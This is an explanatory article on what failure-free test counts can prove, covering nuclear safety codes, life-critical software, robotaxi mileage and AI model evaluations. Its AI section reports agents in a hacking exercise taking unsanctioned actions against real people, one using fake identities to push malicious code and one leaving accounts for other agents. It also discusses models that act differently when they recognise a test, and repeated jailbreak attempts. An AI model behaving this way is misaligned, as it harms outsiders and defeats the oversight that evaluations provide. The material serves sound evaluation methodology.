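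Yu and colleagues (2026) also chose inputs deliberately, but without an adaptive search. For a small break with only two low-pressure injection pumps available, Yu and colleagues used 59 Latin hypercube runs to identify the five most influential inputs. They then made 72 runs at fixed values: six combinations of three physical inputs, each with 12 combinations of pump timing and injection pressure. The estimated probability of staying below their temperature limit was 83.3%. (They set the limit at 600 °C because their coarse model of the core could miss local hot spots.)

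If that estimate is right, 59 random runs of an arrangement this poor would all stay within the limit only about once in 47,000 attempts. The 72 runs give an estimate of how often the limit is exceeded, whereas a failed first-order test only shows that the 95/95 claim can't be made. But the 72 runs don't give a confidence level, and they cover only six combinations of the physical inputs.

### Where surrogates fail

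Most surrogates assume that similar inputs give similar results, but in an accident a small change in an input can switch the flow from one pattern to another. The temperatures in Iooss and Marrel's 500 runs had two peaks, and they suspected that in some runs rising steam kept water from draining back towards the core. Above a certain level of friction, more friction made no difference. A smooth surrogate tends to replace a jump with a gradual slope, so it predicts intermediate temperatures that the code rarely produces. If the jump lies near the acceptance criterion, the surrogate may put runs on the wrong side of the criterion. Such jumps don't affect the validity of Wilks' limit.

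Surrogates are also unreliable outside the range of their training data. OECD/NEA (2025) benchmarked machine-learning models that predict the heat flux at which cooling breaks down, testing them on measurements withheld from the participants. The models did well within the training range but much worse outside it, for instance on tubes wider than 16 mm. Neural networks deteriorated most on these tubes.

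Yu and colleagues' search for the worst case may have a similar problem. They fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to their 59 runs. They used it to estimate that the worst delay in stopping the coolant pumps was 695 seconds, although their list of inputs gives a maximum of 600 seconds for that delay.

An analyst can try to detect a surrogate's unreliable predictions and run those cases with the code instead. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a surrogate for the severe-accident code MAAP, developed with 9,900 scenarios. In 18 of 550 test scenarios, its predictions were worse than the scenario's own average. A screening rule accepted only the 202 scenarios with a low distance score. None of these failed, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate among accepted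 scenarios. But the rule sent the other 63% of scenarios back to MAAP, which is slow.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The US rule defines an evaluation model as the whole calculational framework, including its mathematical models and the procedures for handling inputs and outputs. A surrogate that produces the licensing figure is part of that framework, so the applicant has to justify both the surrogate and the code. Agreement with held-out code runs shows that the surrogate reproduces the code's results, but the applicant still needs experiments to show that the code represents a real accident.

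Marrel and colleagues check most of what a reviewer would want to know about how well the surrogate imitates the code. They measure the share of variance it explains and how often it correctly predicts whether a run exceeds the threshold. They also look for patterns in its errors and check whether its prediction intervals contain the stated share of results.

These checks need enough runs near the threshold. About 30 of Iooss and Marrel's 600 held-out runs should lie above the 95% quantile, compared with only about three if 59 runs were held out. A team that can do several hundred test runs can also compute a high-order Wilks limit, which needs no surrogate. The case for a surrogate is stronger if the team will reuse it for many questions, such as which inputs matter or how the limit changes with different input distributions.

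## Failure-free testing of software and self-driving cars since 1993

A surrogate model has to be fitted to temperatures, and many tests don't produce any. A program that should shut down a reactor either does so or fails. Engineers test the real program instead of simulating an accident, so they don't have to estimate how far a simulation's results differ from reality. But their tests must resemble the program's real use, and they can only count failures.

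### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails a test, which takes the place of the exceedance probability. After n independent tests without a failure, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound again solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 3/n of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

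| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 |

The rule also works for hours or miles. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, t hours without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/t failures per hour. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two, and 7.8 with three.

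A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail such a test. A system with a third of the allowed failure rate has a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993 two pairs of researchers applied this arithmetic to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center put the usual requirement at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of 1 to 10 hours.

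A failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. A tester with a single copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. To claim the target rate with 95% confidence, the tester would need 30 billion failure-free hours, or 3.4 million years on one copy.

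Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate falls as testers remove bugs could save time. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

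In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

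Their main example of a target was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft. They didn't consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. In their Bayesian calculation, if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for t hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of surviving the next billion.

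Both papers conclude that testing alone can't establish such rates before a system enters service. Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for one failure is only 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

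A reactor's shutdown software comes closer, because it acts only on demand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, UK nuclear guidelines barred assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Demonstrating that probability takes 29,956 failure-free tests, which is feasible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report a requirement of one failure in a billion demands for the protection system of a proposed UK reactor, a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free tests. A hundred computers, each simulating one demand a second, could finish them in about a year. Littlewood and Strigini point out that confidence then depends on whether the simulated demands are realistic and whether the program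 that judges each answer is correct.

### Evidence from design, proof and past operation

One reply to the 1993 papers' conclusion is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and make the system follow the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, this is one failure in 93 million hours. Engineers can establish the one-in-a-million failure rate for each version with 3 million tests.

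The calculation assumes that program versions fail independently, and the available experiments contradict this. Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to each of 27 versions of a program and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are intrinsically difficult, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Butler and Finelli note that testers could run a system for 100 years, see no coincident failure and still be wrong to assume independence. By the rule of three, 100 years without a coincident failure only puts an upper bound of about 3.4 per million hours on the rate of such failures.

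Mathematical proof offers a different type of evidence. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit formal methods. Littlewood and Strigini accept that proof helps, but they warn that a proof can contain mistakes and that the formal description of the program and its surroundings on which it rests may be inaccurate.

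Past success with a development method is also limited evidence that a new system will meet its target. If a method has produced ten systems that all met their targets, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the eleventh will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. An 8% chance of missing the target is large when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Even this estimate depends on the new system resembling the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

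By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini saw proof and good practice as evidence that a program may be perfect, rather than as evidence for any particular failure rate. Littlewood and John Rushby applied this idea to a system with two different channels, either of which can make the plant safe. If the first channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the second has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the system's failure probability is at most one in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* presents the resulting formula as pure arithmetic any engineer can do. The hard part is justifying the 1% and showing that doubts about one channel don't also apply to the other.

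This seems the most useful of the replies because it requires two modest claims instead of one very strong one. It suits a shutdown system, where one channel can be simple enough to prove correct, but a car that must recognise pedestrians has no obvious equivalent of that simple channel.

### 275 million miles without a death

Cars have a much easier target than aircraft, because human drivers kill people far more often than once in a billion hours. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from 32,719 US road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a test, so the required number of miles without a death is

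ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles without a fatality needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For reported injuries, which human drivers have at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one are enough.

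Kalra and Paddock called 275 million miles a lower bound, because a real fleet will eventually be involved in a death. They calculated that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles if the fleet's true fatality rate is 20% below the human one, and 215 billion if it is only 5% below.

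Much safer cars need far fewer test miles. A fleet whose true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate has a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Under a plan fixed in advance that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles, the same fleet would pass 87% of the time.

### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

In February 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo announced that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in that distance serious enough for a police report. Two events in a million miles give a 95% upper bound of 6.3 per million. The US rate in 2022 was about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the first million miles were too few to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

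Waymo reported that the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the pace the company reported earlier in the year, over 4 million miles a week, the total would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in early July.

The table below covers crashes in which anyone was seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentage reductions, and the upper bounds are one-sided 95% limits calculated from them.

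| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious or fatal crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 271.3 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.22 |

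For all areas together, the upper bound is about a seventh of the human benchmark. Waymo has had no such crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Atlanta record doesn't yet show a lower rate than that of human drivers, who would be expected to have about two in 8.6 million miles there and would have none about 15% of the time. In Austin, the upper bound is only just below the human benchmark. With the two-sided 95% interval that Waymo uses for its own figures, Austin's upper end is 0.175, just above the benchmark.

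Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the fleet had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

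The fatality rate is still unresolved. Waymo counts fatal crashes among serious crashes and does not compare them separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national figure, if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, and 1.75 if one was. Waymo also excludes cases for which it has not yet obtained the police report, so the count of three could rise.

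Even a bound below 1.09 would be hard to compare with the national figure, which counts deaths and covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five warm areas, and the company advises against using a national average. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The miles driven provide little evidence about safety in snow and none about other companies' cars.

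### When the software changes

Waymo has replaced its software repeatedly since 2023, so the 271.3 million miles cover several versions. The rule of three assumes that p stays the same in every test, but each update may change p.

Littlewood and Strigini discussed the simplest case, in which a program fails and a programmer repairs the fault. The repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be. They argued that the repaired program's behaviour can justify confidence in it only if it runs for a long time without failing. The earlier record becomes useful again once this new running time is long enough to show that the repair did no harm. On the strictest reading, the count of failure-free running restarts from zero after each change.

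Mechanical engineers can often avoid this by changing one part at a time and testing it. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this approach works for complex software, where parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee. They note that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the total by release would leave too little data for each one, and that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. The combined total is a reasonable measure of what the fleet has done so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

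Suppose a release covers 8 million miles in two weeks without a serious crash. The upper bound on its serious crash rate is then 0.37 per million miles, well above the human benchmark of 0.21. A release no safer than human drivers would cause only one or two serious crashes over that distance. If it caused two, the fleet's combined rate would still be less than a tenth of the benchmark, so the problem would not be visible in the combined rate.

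Injury crashes of any severity would reveal a more dangerous release sooner. Over 8 million miles, Waymo's cars should have about five at their usual rate, while human drivers would have about 30. A release as dangerous as human drivers would stand out within days. One that doubled Waymo's usual rate would be harder to detect, because ten crashes instead of five could be chance.

An assessor could also give the old miles partial credit, as a Bayesian analysis does with runs from a similar plant. Waymo instead decides whether to approve each release by evaluating it with several methods against fixed acceptance criteria. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying improvements by driving would take many millions of miles. They likewise recommended simulation and scenario tests before release, followed by pilot studies and regulations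 that change as the evidence comes in.

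## What small numbers of AI tests can show about failure rates

Suppose a developer decides what counts as a failure, such as deleting a file without permission, then runs an AI model through 59 independent test episodes and sees no failures. An episode is one complete task, from the first instruction to the model's last action. As with a shutdown program, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails in less than 5% of episodes.

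Under this claim, a million similar episodes could still contain about 49,500 failures, because the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 4.95%. The true number may be much smaller, or even zero, but 59 tests are too few to show that.

### Ten failed runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise. Agents are models that use other software to work through a task in many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

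AISI listed 19 such actions, but a run with several of them counts as one failure, as does a reactor run that breaks several limits. Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, with a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 13.5%.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats seven different models as one. The counts below follow from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Failed runs | Observed rate | Upper bound |
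|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |

The combined bound of 13.5% is well below the rate observed for Mythos 5 alone. If AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs, the combined rate would probably have been higher, even with the same models.

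The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and it also left accounts that later agents found and used. AISI stopped the exercise when it discovered the problem, so the number of runs may have depended on the results.

The conditions were unusual too. AISI used two simulated networks, gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

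### Tests that differ from real use

A failure-rate bound from tests without failures applies only to tasks that arise in the same way as the tests. Suppose a coding assistant fails in 10% of tasks that involve a live database and never fails in other tasks. If database tasks make up 5% of the tests but 40% of real use, the failure rate is 0.5% in testing and 4% in use. The assistant has a 74% chance of passing all 59 tests, and more tests with the same mix of tasks would only measure the 0.5% rate more precisely.

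In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful requests had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real queries. Kaur adds that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the collections may still resemble deliberate attacks.

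A developer who knows how the tests differ from real use can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each failure by the ratio of its task's share in use to its share in testing. A database failure in the example would count eight times. The correction can't help with tasks that never appear in the tests, or whose share of real use is unknown.

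Another remedy is to take the tests from real use. In a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, the developer removes the old model's answer from recent conversations and has the new model write another. The developer can then predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur and check the prediction after release.

OpenAI studied GPT-5.4 and other models this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method is harder to apply to agents because the developer also has to recreate the files, networks and other software that affect their behaviour.

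OpenAI had five of its models write new answers in about 100,000 public conversations. It notes that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears, about 0.003% is also the 95% upper bound on its rate in such conversations, provided that the grader would have recognised it.

### Users who keep trying

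A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who makes many attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of independent attempts, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Users who learn from each refusal may succeed more often, and a fixed set of test prompts can't put an upper limit on their success rate.

Testers can imitate such users, but they then have to count trials differently. Kaur treats an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. A 95/95 claim would therefore require 59 separate campaigns without a successful attack, and it would apply only to attackers with similar skill and time.

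A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The tester can measure the 90% only by trying the campaign on models known to be unsafe.

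Published results don't always count the same kind of trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google, in its Gemini report, counted a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A "0%" reported without the number of tests gives no bound on the failure rate.

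### Repeated samples of one prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often take several answers to each. These answers tend to succeed or fail together, which makes them less informative than answers to unrelated prompts. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly they agree. It is 0 if answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the measured failure rate increases by a factor called the design effect:

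1 + (m − 1)ρ

When tests come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 3, so 59 tests give about as much information as 20 independent ones. If none fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 13.9%, compared with 4.95% for 59 independent tests.

This is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance, not the chance of a clean sample. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For the same 59 clean answers, that model gives a bound of about 10.6%. A tester who doesn't want to assume a value for the correlation can count the 12 prompts as the trials, which gives 22%.

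A sample without failures gives no sign of whether failures cluster, so the tester has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as an earlier model's failures.

Different prompts can also be too alike. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems, many of them variants of the same template. Across samples of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

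The effect was smaller for programming tasks, where the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu estimated the correlations from separate questions or earlier models' results and used them to widen the intervals. This restored their coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on the average success rate.

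Even when there are no failures, the choice of unit to count can change the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an AI evaluation system for false positives and found none in 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately in each test condition gave 0 out of 54 and an upper bound of 5.4%. The paper based its safety claim on the higher bound, which was still below the 20% tolerance it had set.

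### Failures that the grader misses

Testers often use another language model to decide whether an episode failed. If this grader misses one failure in five at random, the rate of detected failures is only 80% of the true failure rate. The upper bound on the true rate after 59 clean results is therefore 6.2%, and a 95/95 claim requires 74 clean tests. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of clean results can bound how often it occurs.

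The tester can check the grader with the same arithmetic. If the grader flags all of 59 known failures, its miss rate is below 4.95% with 95% confidence. If it then flags none of 59 test episodes, the model's failure rate is below 5.2%. The confidence in that result is at least 90%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% risk of being wrong. The result also requires the known failures to resemble the ones the model would produce.

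Another option is to check a random share of the grader's decisions. Li and colleagues tried this on records of real programming sessions with AI agents. They wanted to stop testing once the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. With a reliable label for every session, this took 3,045 sessions on average. With a cheap grader and random checks, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 reliable labels. Every failure must have some chance of being checked, or the grader could keep missing the same kind.

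Some methods let the grader decline uncertain cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses distribution-free risk control. The developer collects examples with known answers, lets the grader decide only those where its uncertainty is below a threshold, and counts its errors. The method then bounds the error rate by inverting the binomial distribution, as Clopper and Pearson did. If the grader decides 120 examples and gets one wrong, the bound is 3.9%. As with Wilks' limit, the developer doesn't need to know how the uncertainty scores are distributed.

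If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest bound, the stated confidence no longer holds. The developer can avoid this by fixing the order of the thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one that misses the target. A threshold with too high an error rate can then pass only if the first such threshold in the list passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

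### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test episodes as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 10% of the rest. Its failure rate in testing is 1%, so it has a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail in 10% of real episodes. Only about six of the 59 tests provide evidence about real use, and six clean tests give a 95% confidence upper bound of 39% on the real failure rate. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean results would provide evidence about real use.

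Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

The error can also go the other way, since a model that believes a situation is fictional may do things it would avoid in reality. AISI couldn't establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario when they targeted real people.

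### Testing until something passes

As with reactor runs, a model with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a single set of 59 tests, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh sets. A developer who runs one set on each of ten versions of a model, all with a 5% failure rate, also has a 39% chance of finding a version that passes and releasing it. If the developer keeps testing one such model until it completes 59 episodes in a row without a failure, it will always pass eventually, after 392 episodes on average.

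A developer who expects to need up to ten attempts can divide the 5% risk equally among them. An attempt then succeeds only if the model passes all 104 tests. Each attempt also needs new prompts. If the developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then repeats the same 59, a clean result mostly shows that the model can now handle those prompts.

Li and colleagues offer a way to check the results after every episode without losing confidence. It works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is 5% or more. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1, and each clean episode multiplies the money by 1.05, while each failure multiplies it by 0.05. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

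0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

The game is therefore fair, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the failure rate is higher than 5%, the chance is even lower. The developer can stop as soon as the total reaches $20 and claim a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

A plan that lets testers stop at any time needs more episodes to meet the 95/95 criterion than one that fixes the number of tests in advance. It needs 62 episodes with no failures, 124 with one and 187 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 for the fixed plan.

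Li and colleagues' full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points. It also has a different target, the chance of a failure of a kind the tests haven't yet revealed, because developers can fix or prepare for the kinds they already know. The game is valid for one unchanged model, so a developer who restarts it for each new version has the same problem as one who runs ten sets of 59.

### Error bars for small evaluations

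Many AI evaluations report a score with error bars based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large independent sample is approximately normally distributed. For a failure rate r measured in N tests, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N)

With no failures, r and the width of the interval are both zero, so the formula would give a failure rate of exactly 0% after either three or 59 clean tests.

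Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend either Wilson's score interval, a 1927 formula that works better for small samples, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide for most purposes.

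That is good advice for reporting ordinary scores, but a safety claim needs more caution. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over success rates from 0 to 1, while a safety claim usually concerns failure rates near zero and should hold at every such rate. A one-sided Wilson bound falls below 5% after 52 tests without a failure, rather than 59, but a model with a 5% failure rate would pass all 52 tests 6.9% of the time.

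They also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. That model adds the assumption that success rates vary between groups according to a beta distribution.

### Forecasting from the highest risk scores

A pass or a failure doesn't show how close the model came to the other result. A prompt that produces a harmless answer in one test might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it as a risk score.

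These scores can be sorted like temperatures, so the highest of 59 randomly sampled scores is a 95/95 limit. If 1,000 prompts are sampled, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all prompts are riskier than the riskiest one in the sample. But deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so the riskiest prompts in use will be much rarer than 0.3%, and Wilks' method can't estimate their scores.

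Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the upper tail in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line relating the ten highest converted scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest prompt in 100 at one harmful answer in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 at one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then about one harmful answer in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

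The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

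The forecast was still typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores. It was too low 34% of the time, so it is an estimate and not a 95% upper limit.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, they sampled repeatedly and counted any answer containing a key term. Their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three-quarters of cases.

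The method assumes that the tail continues along the same line beyond the test data and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Both assumptions could be wrong when users adapt their prompts to the model's answers, a case Jones and colleagues didn't study.

### Claims from 59, 300 and 3,000 clean tests

The table gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rate when no test fails. The last column uses the approximate design effect.

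| Clean tests | Independent tests, perfect grader | Grader misses one failure in five | Five answers per prompt, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

With 59 tests, a developer can rule out only fairly common failures. With 300, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which may be enough for mistakes that users can easily notice and correct. Even with 3,000, a million similar episodes could still contain about 1,000 failures, so 3,000 tests aren't enough for failures that must almost never happen.

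Most public test collections are smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate if no test fails and the tests are independent. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave the correlation between tests.

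A developer who ran 300 tests and saw no failures could write: "This version did not fail in 300 episodes drawn at random from last month's conversations. With 95% confidence, it fails in less than 1% of such episodes." The developer should also report the grader's miss rate, how many answers came from each prompt, and how many earlier test sets or versions failed.

Showing that one version's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, but showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes many more. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each version, and even then the test has a 20% chance of missing the improvement.
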